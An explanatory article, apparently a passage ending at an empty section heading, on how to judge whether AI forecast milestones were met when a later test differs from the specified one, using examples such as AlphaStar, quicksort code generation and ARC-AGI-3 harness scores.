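# Judging whether a forecast milestone was met when the later test differs from the one specified

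## What a forecast milestone specifies and how it is judged

A forecast of technical progress often names a milestone, an achievement that the forecaster predicts will or will not happen by some date. Milestones appear in surveys of experts, in public bets and on websites that collect probabilities from thousands of people. To make the forecast checkable, the forecaster writes a specification, which states the conditions under which the milestone counts as met. The test it describes is the specified test. Years can pass before anyone builds a system worth testing, and the people who test it may never have heard of the forecast. They choose materials and grading to suit their own purposes. If their test differs from the specified one, it is a substitute test, and somebody has to decide whether its result settles the forecast.

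In an invented case, a forecaster gives a 70% probability that by 31 December 2027 an AI system will translate 100 spoken news reports from audio alone, and that two professional translators who do not know the source will accept at least 90 of the translations. Some months before the deadline, a company announces success. Its engineers gave the system typed text, used 50 reports, and graded the translations with a program that compares each one with a reference version. The program passed 46 of the 50, or 92%.

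### The parts of a specification

An author has to fix eight things before a test of this kind has a definite result.

| Part | What it fixes | The forecaster's milestone | The company's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | what may attempt the task | "an AI system" | the company's own system |
| Interface | what the system receives as input and what actions it may take | audio alone | typed text |
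| Resources | time, computing power, outside tools, number of attempts | unstated | unreported |
| Task set | which tasks, and how many | 100 spoken news reports | 50 news reports |
| Grader | who or what judges the output | two professional translators | a scoring program |
| Pass mark | the result that counts as success | at least 90 of 100 | 46 of 50 passed |
| Date | the deadline | 31 December 2027 | before the deadline |
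| Accepted evidence | what record of the result will do | unstated | a company announcement |

The company plainly departed from the specification on interface, task set and grader. The forecaster wrote nothing about resources or evidence, so nobody can say whether the company departed from her conditions on those points.

Such gaps are to be expected, because the usual template for a forecasting question covers less than the table. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language models as forecasters, includes a prompt that defines the resolution criteria as the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. That is enough for an unemployment rate, which a statistical office measures under its own rules. AI milestones often have no such office, so the description of the event has to specify the interface, the resources, the tasks, the grader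 and the pass mark, and any detail it omits remains undecided.

It is easy to forget to specify what resources a system may use. The forecaster's wording permits a system that makes a thousand attempts at each report and keeps the best one, and does not clearly forbid one that searches the web for a published translation. "An AI system" may or may not cover a speech recogniser joined to a separate translation program. The reports could come from a newsreader in a studio or a correspondent shouting over traffic, in Spanish or Amharic.

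Even the parts she did state are ambiguous. "Source" here means whoever or whatever produced the translation, since the aim is to stop graders favouring people over machines, but a professional translator would more naturally read it as the original text. The pass mark is more ambiguous still, because it could mean that each translator must accept at least 90 translations or that both must accept the same 90. If each rejects ten and the two sets do not overlap, both accept only 80, so the milestone is met on the first reading and missed on the second.

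Deadlines need conventions for time zones and for which date counts. Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, uses Coordinated Universal Time when a question names no time zone. For questions about when something will happen, it uses the time the event met the criteria, even if the evidence becomes conclusive only later. Under that rule, a translation test run in December 2027 and published in February 2028 would meet an end-of-2027 deadline. A forecaster who took the deadline to apply to publication would consider the test late.

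### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who study choices under uncertainty, have a check for wording like this. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) advised interviewers to ask whether a clairvoyant could give the value of an uncertain quantity as a single number without requesting clarification. A milestone passes the equivalent check if someone who knew all the facts of the future could say yes or no without asking what the author meant. If they would also need to use judgement, the wording leaves something unspecified.

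Their example of a failure is "price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether the buying or the selling price was wanted. Their repaired version is the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago Commodity Exchange on 30 June 1980. This still leaves out the kind of wheat. Presumably the exchange's trading rules would settle that, in which case the question is clear only when read together with those rules.

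The forecaster's milestone fails the clairvoyance test on several points, since the clairvoyant would have to ask about attempts, languages and the meaning of "accept at least 90". The forecaster could specify all of this in advance, but that would make the milestone narrower. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance in the tournaments he uses to study forecasters. Questions that pass the clairvoyance test leave little room for debate about who was right, but they tend to concern small things, while policymakers care about large ones such as the stability of the eurozone. He proposed asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. A single AI milestone is not part of such a cluster. The forecaster chose 100 news reports to learn about machine translation in general, but each condition she adds for clarity makes the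 result a little more specific to those 100 reports.

A question can also pass the clairvoyant check when its author writes it and fail later. Suppose a forecaster closes every gap by naming an existing test with its own recordings, graders and published rules, so the clairvoyant seems to have nothing left to ask. Two years later, the test's maintainers find faults in the recordings, replace forty of them and tighten the standard for acceptance. If a system passes the old version and fails the new one, the test's name is no longer enough to settle the question. The maintainers might also run out of money and discontinue the test. Strictly speaking, the question was flawed from the start, because a real clairvoyant would have foreseen the revision and asked which version the forecaster meant. But authors can check a question only against the futures they imagine, and they can easily overlook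 the possibility that a test will be revised or abandoned.

According to Metaculus, question writers often leave assumptions unstated, including the assumption that a data source will keep its methodology. It recommends writing down what happens if such an assumption fails, but concedes that writers do not always manage this because the failures are hard to foresee. If a source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the platform's administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question rules that out. This may be harmless for a price series, but when the source is an AI test, the dispute becomes whether the substitute test is equivalent.

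Missing data is a common reason for carefully written forecasting questions to fail, judging by a small sample. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 1,499 questions and screen them for ambiguity. An expert checked a random 100 by hand and found three that could not have a valid answer, all because data was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the necessary figures for the other two. They estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on the human-curated platform they used for comparison. Their questions ran for about three months, and a milestone set years ahead leaves much more time for something to go wrong.

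There is less evidence for AI questions over longer periods. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reported that 69 of 111 questions had an unambiguous answer by June 2023. Some questions ran for more than six years, so many of the other 42 may not have been due yet, and the figure cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Resolution, by the words or by the intent

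The resolution of a forecast milestone is the decision that it was met, was not met or cannot be judged. Metaculus divides "cannot be judged" into two categories. Its administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict. Since April 2023 they have also been able to annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is flawed. If two newspapers gave contradictory accounts of what the translators had decided, the translation milestone would be ambiguous. If everybody agreed that a system had passed the old version of a named test and failed the new one, and the specification did not say which version to use, annulment would fit better.

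The verdict depends largely on whether the judge goes by the exact words of the specification or by what its author meant to measure. Read literally, the milestone is not shown to have been met by the company's announcement, because the test used typed text where the specification called for audio, and a program where it called for two translators. Reading by intent requires knowing the forecaster's purpose, and her sentence fits at least two. She may have wanted to know when machines could carry the meaning of the news from one language into another, in which case the typed test covers much of what she cared about. Or she may have run a service that monitors foreign radio and wanted to know when it could do without human listeners, in which case the audio was essential.

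Metaculus follows a question's written criteria literally "whenever possible" and likens them to a legal contract, because two careful forecasters who understood a question differently would otherwise get different scores through no fault of their own. The criteria also take precedence over any conflicting background material, where an author might explain what the question is for. The rule still allows for a reasonable interpretation of the text. One of the platform's hypothetical examples is a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The 1945 bombings would not count, because a sensible reader would take the question to mean the next detonation. But a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations resolved as ambiguous, because Facebook already had one and the author had not known it.

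A judge who guesses at the intent behind a milestone can end up judging a different question, especially if the judge already has a view about how fast AI is moving. Tetlock describes a similar mistake in a forecasting tournament. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some forecasters with strong views treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, which, as Tetlock points out, could have got there in many ways.

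A judge can make two errors. One is to declare a milestone met too early, as when the company's system does well on typed text but fails on a noisy recording. The other is to deny a milestone that was met, as when the system would have easily passed the audio test but nobody ran it. The literal reading mostly protects against the first error but makes the second more likely. It doesn't always prevent the first, because a developer could satisfy every word of the forecaster's sentence with 100 ten-second weather bulletins, read slowly. In that case, the reading by intent is stricter. Which reading to prefer depends partly on what other evidence exists.

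Bosse and colleagues found both errors when they compared their automated judges with the expert's 100 answers. The automated system had resolved one question as Yes that should have been No, and one as No that should have been Yes. It had also given a verdict on two questions that it should have annulled. Elsewhere in the set, agents built on one model misjudged a question about whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. They relied on an absence of search results, but an obscure administrative act can easily take place without producing any. An audio translation test that a laboratory ran and never wrote up would be just as hard to find. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve as No.

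Vague wording protects forecasters from both kinds of verdict. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. They also describe how forecasters in trouble argue that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A full specification is meant to rule out both defences. A substitute test makes them available again, since the forecaster can call 92% on typed text a near miss and say that the audio version is only months away.

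### The Brier score

Once a judge has resolved a forecast as true or false, its accuracy becomes a number. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the forecaster who gave the translation milestone 70%, the two possible verdicts contribute

(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if met, and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if not met.

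Her score is the average of such terms over all her resolved forecasts. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Metaculus reports 0.107, a good score, for its combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021. If a question's administrators annul it or call it ambiguous, it contributes no term, so a forecast with the verdict "cannot be judged" does not affect her score.

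## When a result on a different test can settle the question

The company in the translation example ran a different test from the one the forecaster specified, but its result may still be useful. A substitute test can sometimes settle a milestone as firmly as the specified test would. That depends on whether a system could pass one test but not the other.

### Stricter and easier tests

A test is stricter than another if any system that can pass it can also pass the other. Suppose the forecaster had named her 100 recordings, and a laboratory later uses those and 50 more, with the same two translators and a pass mark of 140 out of 150. A system that passes has at most ten rejections in total, so it has at most ten among the original 100 and meets her mark of 90. A system that fails might have had all its rejections on the extra recordings, so a failure leaves the milestone open.

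If the laboratory had kept the forecaster's 90% threshold and required 135 acceptable translations out of 150, its test would have looked harder than hers without being stricter. All fifteen permitted rejections could have fallen among her 100 recordings, leaving only 85 acceptable translations there instead of the 90 she required.

Suppose the laboratory makes the test easier by giving the system a typed transcript with each of her 100 recordings. Any system that can work from the audio alone can ignore the transcript, so a system that fails with the transcript would have failed without it. A pass doesn't show whether the milestone was met, because the system may have used only the transcript.

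| Substitute test, compared with the specified test | System passes | System fails | Translation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | milestone met | open | 50 extra recordings, at most ten rejections in all |
| Easier | open | this system has not met it | a transcript supplied along with the audio |
| Harder in one respect, easier in another | open | open | the company's typed reports, graded by a program |

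The company's test belongs in the bottom row. It is easier in some ways, because the system reads typed text instead of listening to audio and translates 50 reports instead of 100. But the scoring program may reject a good translation for unusual wording that a professional translator would accept. So neither a score of 50 out of 50 nor a score of 20 would have settled whether the milestone was met. Typed text is also not easier for every system, since one built to accept only audio could not begin the company's test.

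Contests between people and machines usually belong in the bottom row too. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven ways a game can favour one side: what each player perceives, what actions it can take, its experience of the game, the knowledge others have compiled for it, its computing power, its emotions and fatigue, and its common sense. Programs tend to have the advantage in some of these and people in others, as in the strategy game StarCraft. They conclude that a completely fair match would require a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. If a forecast says a machine will beat people "under equal conditions", a strict judge could therefore reject every match that anyone is likely to hold.

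A shorter time limit normally makes a test stricter, because a system that succeeds in one hour would also succeed in two. This holds only if the pass mark stays fixed. If the mark is the score of human experts who get the same amount of time, shortening the limit lowers their score too, so a system that beats them in a short test may still lose to them in a longer one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32.

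The rule for failures applies only to the system that took the test. The forecaster's milestone is about "an AI system", so when one system fails an easier test, another may still have met the milestone. A single pass on a stricter test is enough to show that the milestone was met.

The other qualification is that a test that looks easier can contain a hidden obstacle. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence (what a system knows or can do) and performance (how it behaves on a given occasion). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

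A language model can also fail a test because of the form in which it has to answer. An earlier study had concluded that language models lag behind people at answering short questions such as who had kissed whom. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested one of the models, Llama-2-70B, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong one-word answers. The right answer was more probable on every item, although the model had done worse than people when it had to write its answers out. If the specified test accepts probabilities and the substitute requires written answers, the substitute is harder in that respect, and failing it doesn't show whether the milestone was met. If the specified test also requires written answers, the model has failed on the forecaster's terms, even if it assigned higher probabilities to the right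 answers.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

In each of these examples, the conditions show which test is stricter, because one test includes all of the other's tasks and more, or provides the same inputs except one. A test that people find harder isn't necessarily stricter, because what makes a task hard for people may not make it hard for machines. For example, a system that can translate a philosophy lecture may not be able to translate the news.

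Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, checked this assumption by giving 21 language models exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known. They looked at the third that students had found hardest. In the US medical licensing exam, 70.4% of those questions were solved by more than 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of all the medical questions, so the questions hardest for students were only slightly harder for the models than the full set. In mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, the figure for the hardest third was 32.2%.

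In their data, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were too hard for more than half of the models. In some other kinds of task, though, a model that can do what people find hard may still fail at what they find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes word puzzles in which people found "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 80% of the time. The models missed such words more than 92% of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

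How difficult a task is for people still gives some information about how difficult it is for AI systems. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, provided that researchers have a good measure of difficulty. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that tasks easy for people tend to be easy for models, but that larger models had no range of easy tasks on which they were reliable. Such a correlation can raise or lower the probability that a milestone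 was met, but it cannot show that one test is stricter than another, because that would have to hold without exception.

The human score also depends on how the test is given. People answered 85% of the questions correctly when Rakshit and colleagues showed them each statement and its question together, but 73% when the question appeared only after the statement had gone. GPT-4 beat only the lower score, while the newer GPT-5 beat both. Whether GPT-4 met a milestone of "better than people" would therefore depend on whether the people could reread the statement.

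Researchers who compare minds sometimes have good reason to test each with different materials. Firestone describes an experiment in which people could name the object in a cropped photograph until the crop shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy fell sharply. Image-recognition networks declined gradually in accuracy on the same crops, which seemed to show a deep difference between human and machine vision. But the experimenters had selected the crops by testing people. When another team selected crops by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy also fell sharply. Selecting crops separately for people and networks allows a fairer comparison of how the two process images. But it does not help a judge decide whether a machine has met a milestone that requires recognising the crops selected for people, because a fairer test is not necessarily stricter.

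### Putting a probability on an open result

Four of the six verdicts in the table are "open", but a result that leaves the verdict open can still be strong evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong. The formula uses the probability before the result, called the prior, and two likelihoods: the chance that a system would pass the substitute test if it could pass the specified one, and the chance that it would pass the substitute test if it could not pass the specified one.

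Suppose that a judge, before hearing of the company's result, gives a probability of 0.30 that its system could pass the audio test. The judge thinks that a system with that ability would pass the company's typed test with probability 0.90, and that a system without it would pass with probability 0.40, since many systems that translate text well cannot cope with a noisy recording. After the pass, the probability that the milestone is met becomes

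(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49.

Of 1,000 such systems, 300 have the ability, and 270 of those pass. The other 700 lack it, and 280 of those pass. A system picked at random from the 550 that passed is slightly more likely to lack the ability than to have it. With these numbers, a failure would have been more informative, lowering the probability that the system has the ability from 0.30 to about 0.07.

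Suppose an independent laboratory also reports that the system transcribes noisy radio almost without error. The judge considers this report practically certain if the system could pass the audio test, and gives it a one-in-eight chance if it could not. The chance that a system without the ability produces both results is 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05, so the probability that the milestone is met rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89.

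The rules for stricter and easier tests are the extreme cases of this calculation. A system without the ability cannot pass a stricter test, so a pass raises any prior above zero to 1. Failure on an easier test lowers any prior below 1 to zero, because a system with the ability would always pass it.

The judge should not take the prior from the forecast being judged, because the forecaster's confidence would then count as evidence that she was right. She gave her milestone 70%, and if the judge started from that figure, the probability that it was met would be 0.84 after the company's pass, instead of 0.49.

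The likelihoods are usually the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The best source for them is bridging systems, which have taken both tests, but there are seldom many. Suppose the judge's 0.40 came from five earlier systems that failed the audio test, two of which passed the typed one. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of five is 5.3% to 85.3%, and the final probability falls from 0.88 to 0.31 across that range. The interval may also be too narrow, because it treats the five systems as independent. Li and colleagues found that question difficulty was more similar between models than between models and students, so five models may provide less evidence than five independent systems would.

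Without such records, a judge has to rely on expert opinion, which is more credible if the expert gave it before the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an essay before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The essay gave AlphaProof, Google's system for writing formal proofs, a 70% chance of a gold medal but only a 5% chance of impressing with its creativity, because it might win through long case-by-case arguments. If the milestone were creative problem-solving and the medal were the substitute test, a gold medal would have been weak evidence that the milestone was met. Even if every creative performance won gold, at most 5 of every 70 golds, or about 7%, would be creative.

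The same essay points out that Google might release AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive. A judge who sees only the successes can give them far too much weight. Suppose the translation company tried five substitute tests and announced whichever one went well. If a system without the ability had a 0.40 chance of passing each test independently, it would pass at least one 92% of the time. The announcement would then raise the judge's probability from 0.30 to only 0.32.

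Someone could object that this calculation only moves the dispute. People who used to argue about whether the typed test counts will argue about whether the likelihood is 0.40 or 0.05, and whoever chooses the number will decide the verdict. The objection has some force, particularly when no system has taken both tests and the experts disagree. The calculation then makes opinions look more precise than they are, and the judge has good reason to leave the milestone unresolved.

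But the new dispute is narrower, and an experiment could often settle it. Whether a typed test "really counts" is partly a question about words, whereas anyone with a few systems that fail on noisy audio can check how often they pass on typed text. The calculation also shows how much the disagreement matters. If one judge puts the likelihood of such a pass at 0.05 and another at 0.10, their probabilities that the milestone was met are 0.89 and 0.79, and they may accept that difference. If they have agreed to call the milestone met only above 0.95, both fall short, because with the other numbers unchanged the likelihood would have to be about 0.02 or lower. They can agree on the threshold and the likelihoods before the result arrives, when neither knows which choice will favour their side.

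### Three dates

Even a conclusive pass can leave people disputing whether the milestone was met on time. Suppose the forecaster's deadline is the end of 2027. The company finishes its system in November 2027, a laboratory runs the forecaster's exact test in January 2028, and the results appear in April. The system had the ability before the deadline, but it was tested and the results were published afterward.

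Metaculus's rule, which goes by when an event met the criteria, excludes the April date. Whether the answer is November or January depends on whether the event is having the ability or demonstrating it. The forecaster wrote that a system "will translate" 100 reports, which, read literally, requires a demonstration. If she meant to predict what machines would be capable of, the right date is November. *Just aware enough* (2026) discusses a definition of capability that fits this second reading, because a model can meet it before anyone tests the model. On that definition, a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries".

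A pass in January is evidence of what a system could do the previous November only if the system stayed the same in between. If its engineers retrained it in December, or connected it to a tool that didn't exist in November, the pass doesn't show what the earlier version could do. In general, a pass shows that the ability existed by the date of the test, though it may have existed long before.

Failures are harder to date, because published papers often omit when the test took place. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those they could read in full gave the test date. They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. For comparison, Anthropic's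 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, so the typical lag may depend on which papers are included.

They estimate that about half of the abstracts nevertheless present their conclusions as being about "AI" in general. A paper published in December 2027 might therefore report that AI cannot translate radio news when its authors had tested a weak model the previous spring. A judge who assumed that the test was run at the time of publication, on the best model available, would take the paper as proof that the forecaster's milestone had been missed.

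## Differences in interface, inputs and resources

A judge can know which system took a test, and when, without knowing the conditions it worked under. Developers often change several conditions at once, and some changes help the system while others hinder it.

### What the system sees and how fast it may act

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them in less than a year if it chose to. One task involved StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. The system had to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median answer gave an even chance of this becoming feasible within five years.

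*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, had reached the game's highest league. Instead of video, AlphaStar received at each step a map divided into 128 by 128 squares and a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the position, health and other attributes of each. It could read a soldier's damage as a number, while a person has to spot the damaged soldier in a crowd of moving figures. The list also included facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a visible enemy unit can attack again. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as a human player does, and it received only basic information about enemy units outside the camera's view, but it could select its own units anywhere.

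AlphaStar's speed was more restricted than the milestone required. AI Impacts set no limit on how fast a system could act, while DeepMind allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it observed, and had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the game's counter could register one of these actions as up to three, so the cap allowed up to 792 counted actions a minute. In practice AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317.

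The inputs were therefore easier than specified and the speed limits stricter, so neither a win nor a loss could settle the milestone by itself. The evidence is mixed on whether AlphaStar would have beaten anyone if DeepMind had not limited its speed. In December 2018 an earlier version, with no camera and looser speed limits, won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. Korzekwa studied the replays in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). In every win over Komincz, AlphaStar averaged nearly 500 actions a minute or more during its fastest five seconds of combat, and Korzekwa could not confidently say that any professional exceeded 450 in combat. He concluded that the difference was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

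But when Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the later AlphaStar in a simplified setting, the ones with a looser cap on how fast they could act played worse. The researchers suggest that these agents may have refined small manoeuvres instead of learning strategy. A player with a looser cap can still act slowly, so loosening the cap cannot make the game harder, but it apparently made the training less effective.

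It is also unclear how much the missing video mattered. Korzekwa, writing shortly before the Grandmaster result, considered the survey's forecast unresolved because AI Impacts had specified a system that received only video. He had the impression, from talking to people who knew more about machine learning, that the ability to play from video was feasible to add. If so, the milestone might have been feasible in the survey's sense even though no laboratory had achieved it.

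People also disagree about who "the best human players" are. If the phrase covers any professional, the ten wins in December 2018 count in AlphaStar's favour, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. If it means the champions, AlphaStar fell short. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that the program beat "all but the very best" and placed in the top 0.15% of the 90,000 players on the European servers, with roughly 135 people above it.

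The ratings allow a rough check of the 50% mark. Blizzard, the game's publisher, estimates a player's chance of winning as about Φ(d/568), where d is the player's lead in rating points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar was rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races. Wünsch, who advised DeepMind on making the conditions fair, was rated about 6,334. By this formula, AlphaStar would beat him 46% of the time with its best race and 19% with its worst, and it would do worse against a champion.

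Even these figures may overstate AlphaStar's strength, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not prepare for it. In January 2019 Komincz beat a version that used the in-game camera by finding and exploiting a blatant weakness, although that version had only half as much training as the ones that beat him.

### What the system received beforehand

AlphaStar learned partly from 971,000 recorded games between human players. That hardly disqualifies it, since "given a video of the screen" seems to describe what the system receives while it plays. Another milestone in the same survey is harder to interpret. It required a system to write concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. AI Impacts told respondents to suppose the system was "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and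 several examples of quicksort sorting lists.

A language model trained on public code can easily write quicksort, but its training data almost certainly contained many versions of it. People who have scored the survey's forecasts disagree about whether such a model meets the milestone.

The argument for accepting it is that "given" refers to the material that comes with the task, as in the StarCraft milestone. AI Impacts could restrict training explicitly when it wanted to, as in its milestone for the board game Go, which requires a system to defeat the best players while "training only on" as many games as they have played. That limit excludes the method DeepMind used for AlphaGo, which had probably played a hundred million games against itself.

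The argument against relies on the wording of two other milestones. One is to translate speech in a new language "given only" unlimited subtitled films in that language. AI Impacts adds that the system may have training data for other languages, which would be unnecessary to say if "given only" did not restrict training. The other is to learn to sort very long lists "without being given the form of the solution". AI Impacts mentions a type of program that had already learned to sort long lists, but from step-by-step records of the computation, which contain much of the solution's form. In that milestone, at least, a system can be "given" something through its training.

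This second argument seems stronger, but a judge cannot apply it literally. A system that had seen only a specification and some half-sorted lists would not know Python, and the public Python code it could learn from is full of sorting routines. A reasonable compromise would allow training on Python code that does not implement quicksort, much as the translation milestone allows training on other languages. This would also suit the milestone's probable purpose, which was to find out whether a system could work out an algorithm from examples. On this reading, an ordinary language model's success does not settle whether the milestone was met, because nobody can tell whether the model worked out the code or remembered it.

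Asking the model for quicksort by name, as in a casual demonstration, doesn't meet even the lenient reading, because the system may not receive the name. A tester could easily fix this by supplying only the specification and the examples. The tester could also address the strict reading by inventing a sorting procedure that appears in no public code, showing the model several lists at each stage of it, and asking for a program that does the same. A pass would be good evidence that the model could have managed quicksort without having seen it, but a failure might only mean that the invented procedure was harder to work out.

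### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. Systems score higher for completing levels in fewer actions, measured against people who completed them. A language model needs a harness to play, which is software that feeds it each new game state, manages its memory and passes on its actions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

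ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

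| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Each headline figure is the best in its column, so the two differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At the same effort, the gap is about 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

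Astra is a bridging system because it has scores from both the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness. Three of its settings scored about 98% with the Provider Adapter but 59.3%, 38.6% and 17.5% on the Standard harness. Their Standard harness scores could not have been predicted from their Provider Adapter scores alone.

In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When they preserved its reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argue that evaluators should use these settings because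 OpenAI uses them in its own products. Human players also remember their plans between moves, which supports their case.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness's shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. But its co-founder François Chollet did not reject OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepted general-purpose settings available to all users, as long as the settings and their costs are clear.

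When Astra came out, OpenAI and ARC Prize emphasised different scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize published both scores and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Which score counts depends on the forecast. These three invented forecasts all have a deadline at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
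| An AI system, using any general-purpose software, scores at least 90% | 99.9% | met |
| A model scores at least 90% on the harness that all providers share | 62.7% | not met by Astra |
| A team wins the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize | neither score | still open |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that competition entries run under strict computing limits. A company's score on a commercial service doesn't win the prize, however high it is.

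A forecast that named only "the official ARC-AGI-3 score" would be harder to resolve, particularly if it was written when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The official leaderboard then excluded custom-built harnesses and gave every model the same system prompt, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under those rules the answer would be 62.7%. But ARC Prize said the rules were meant to keep out human ingenuity built into task-specific systems, and OpenAI did not build its memory features for these games. A judge who goes by intent could therefore accept 99.9%. Annulling the question would be safer, unless its author had said which harness to use or what to do if ARC Prize added another.

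Mixing harnesses also distorts the apparent rate of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published without a caveat. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That 55-point gain is still large, but a forecaster who used the mismatched pair to predict the next model's score would start from a gain of 92 points. Sol's 38.3% is not a good substitute, because it comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. On 28 October 2026 the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two scores for Astra.

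### Time, money and human help

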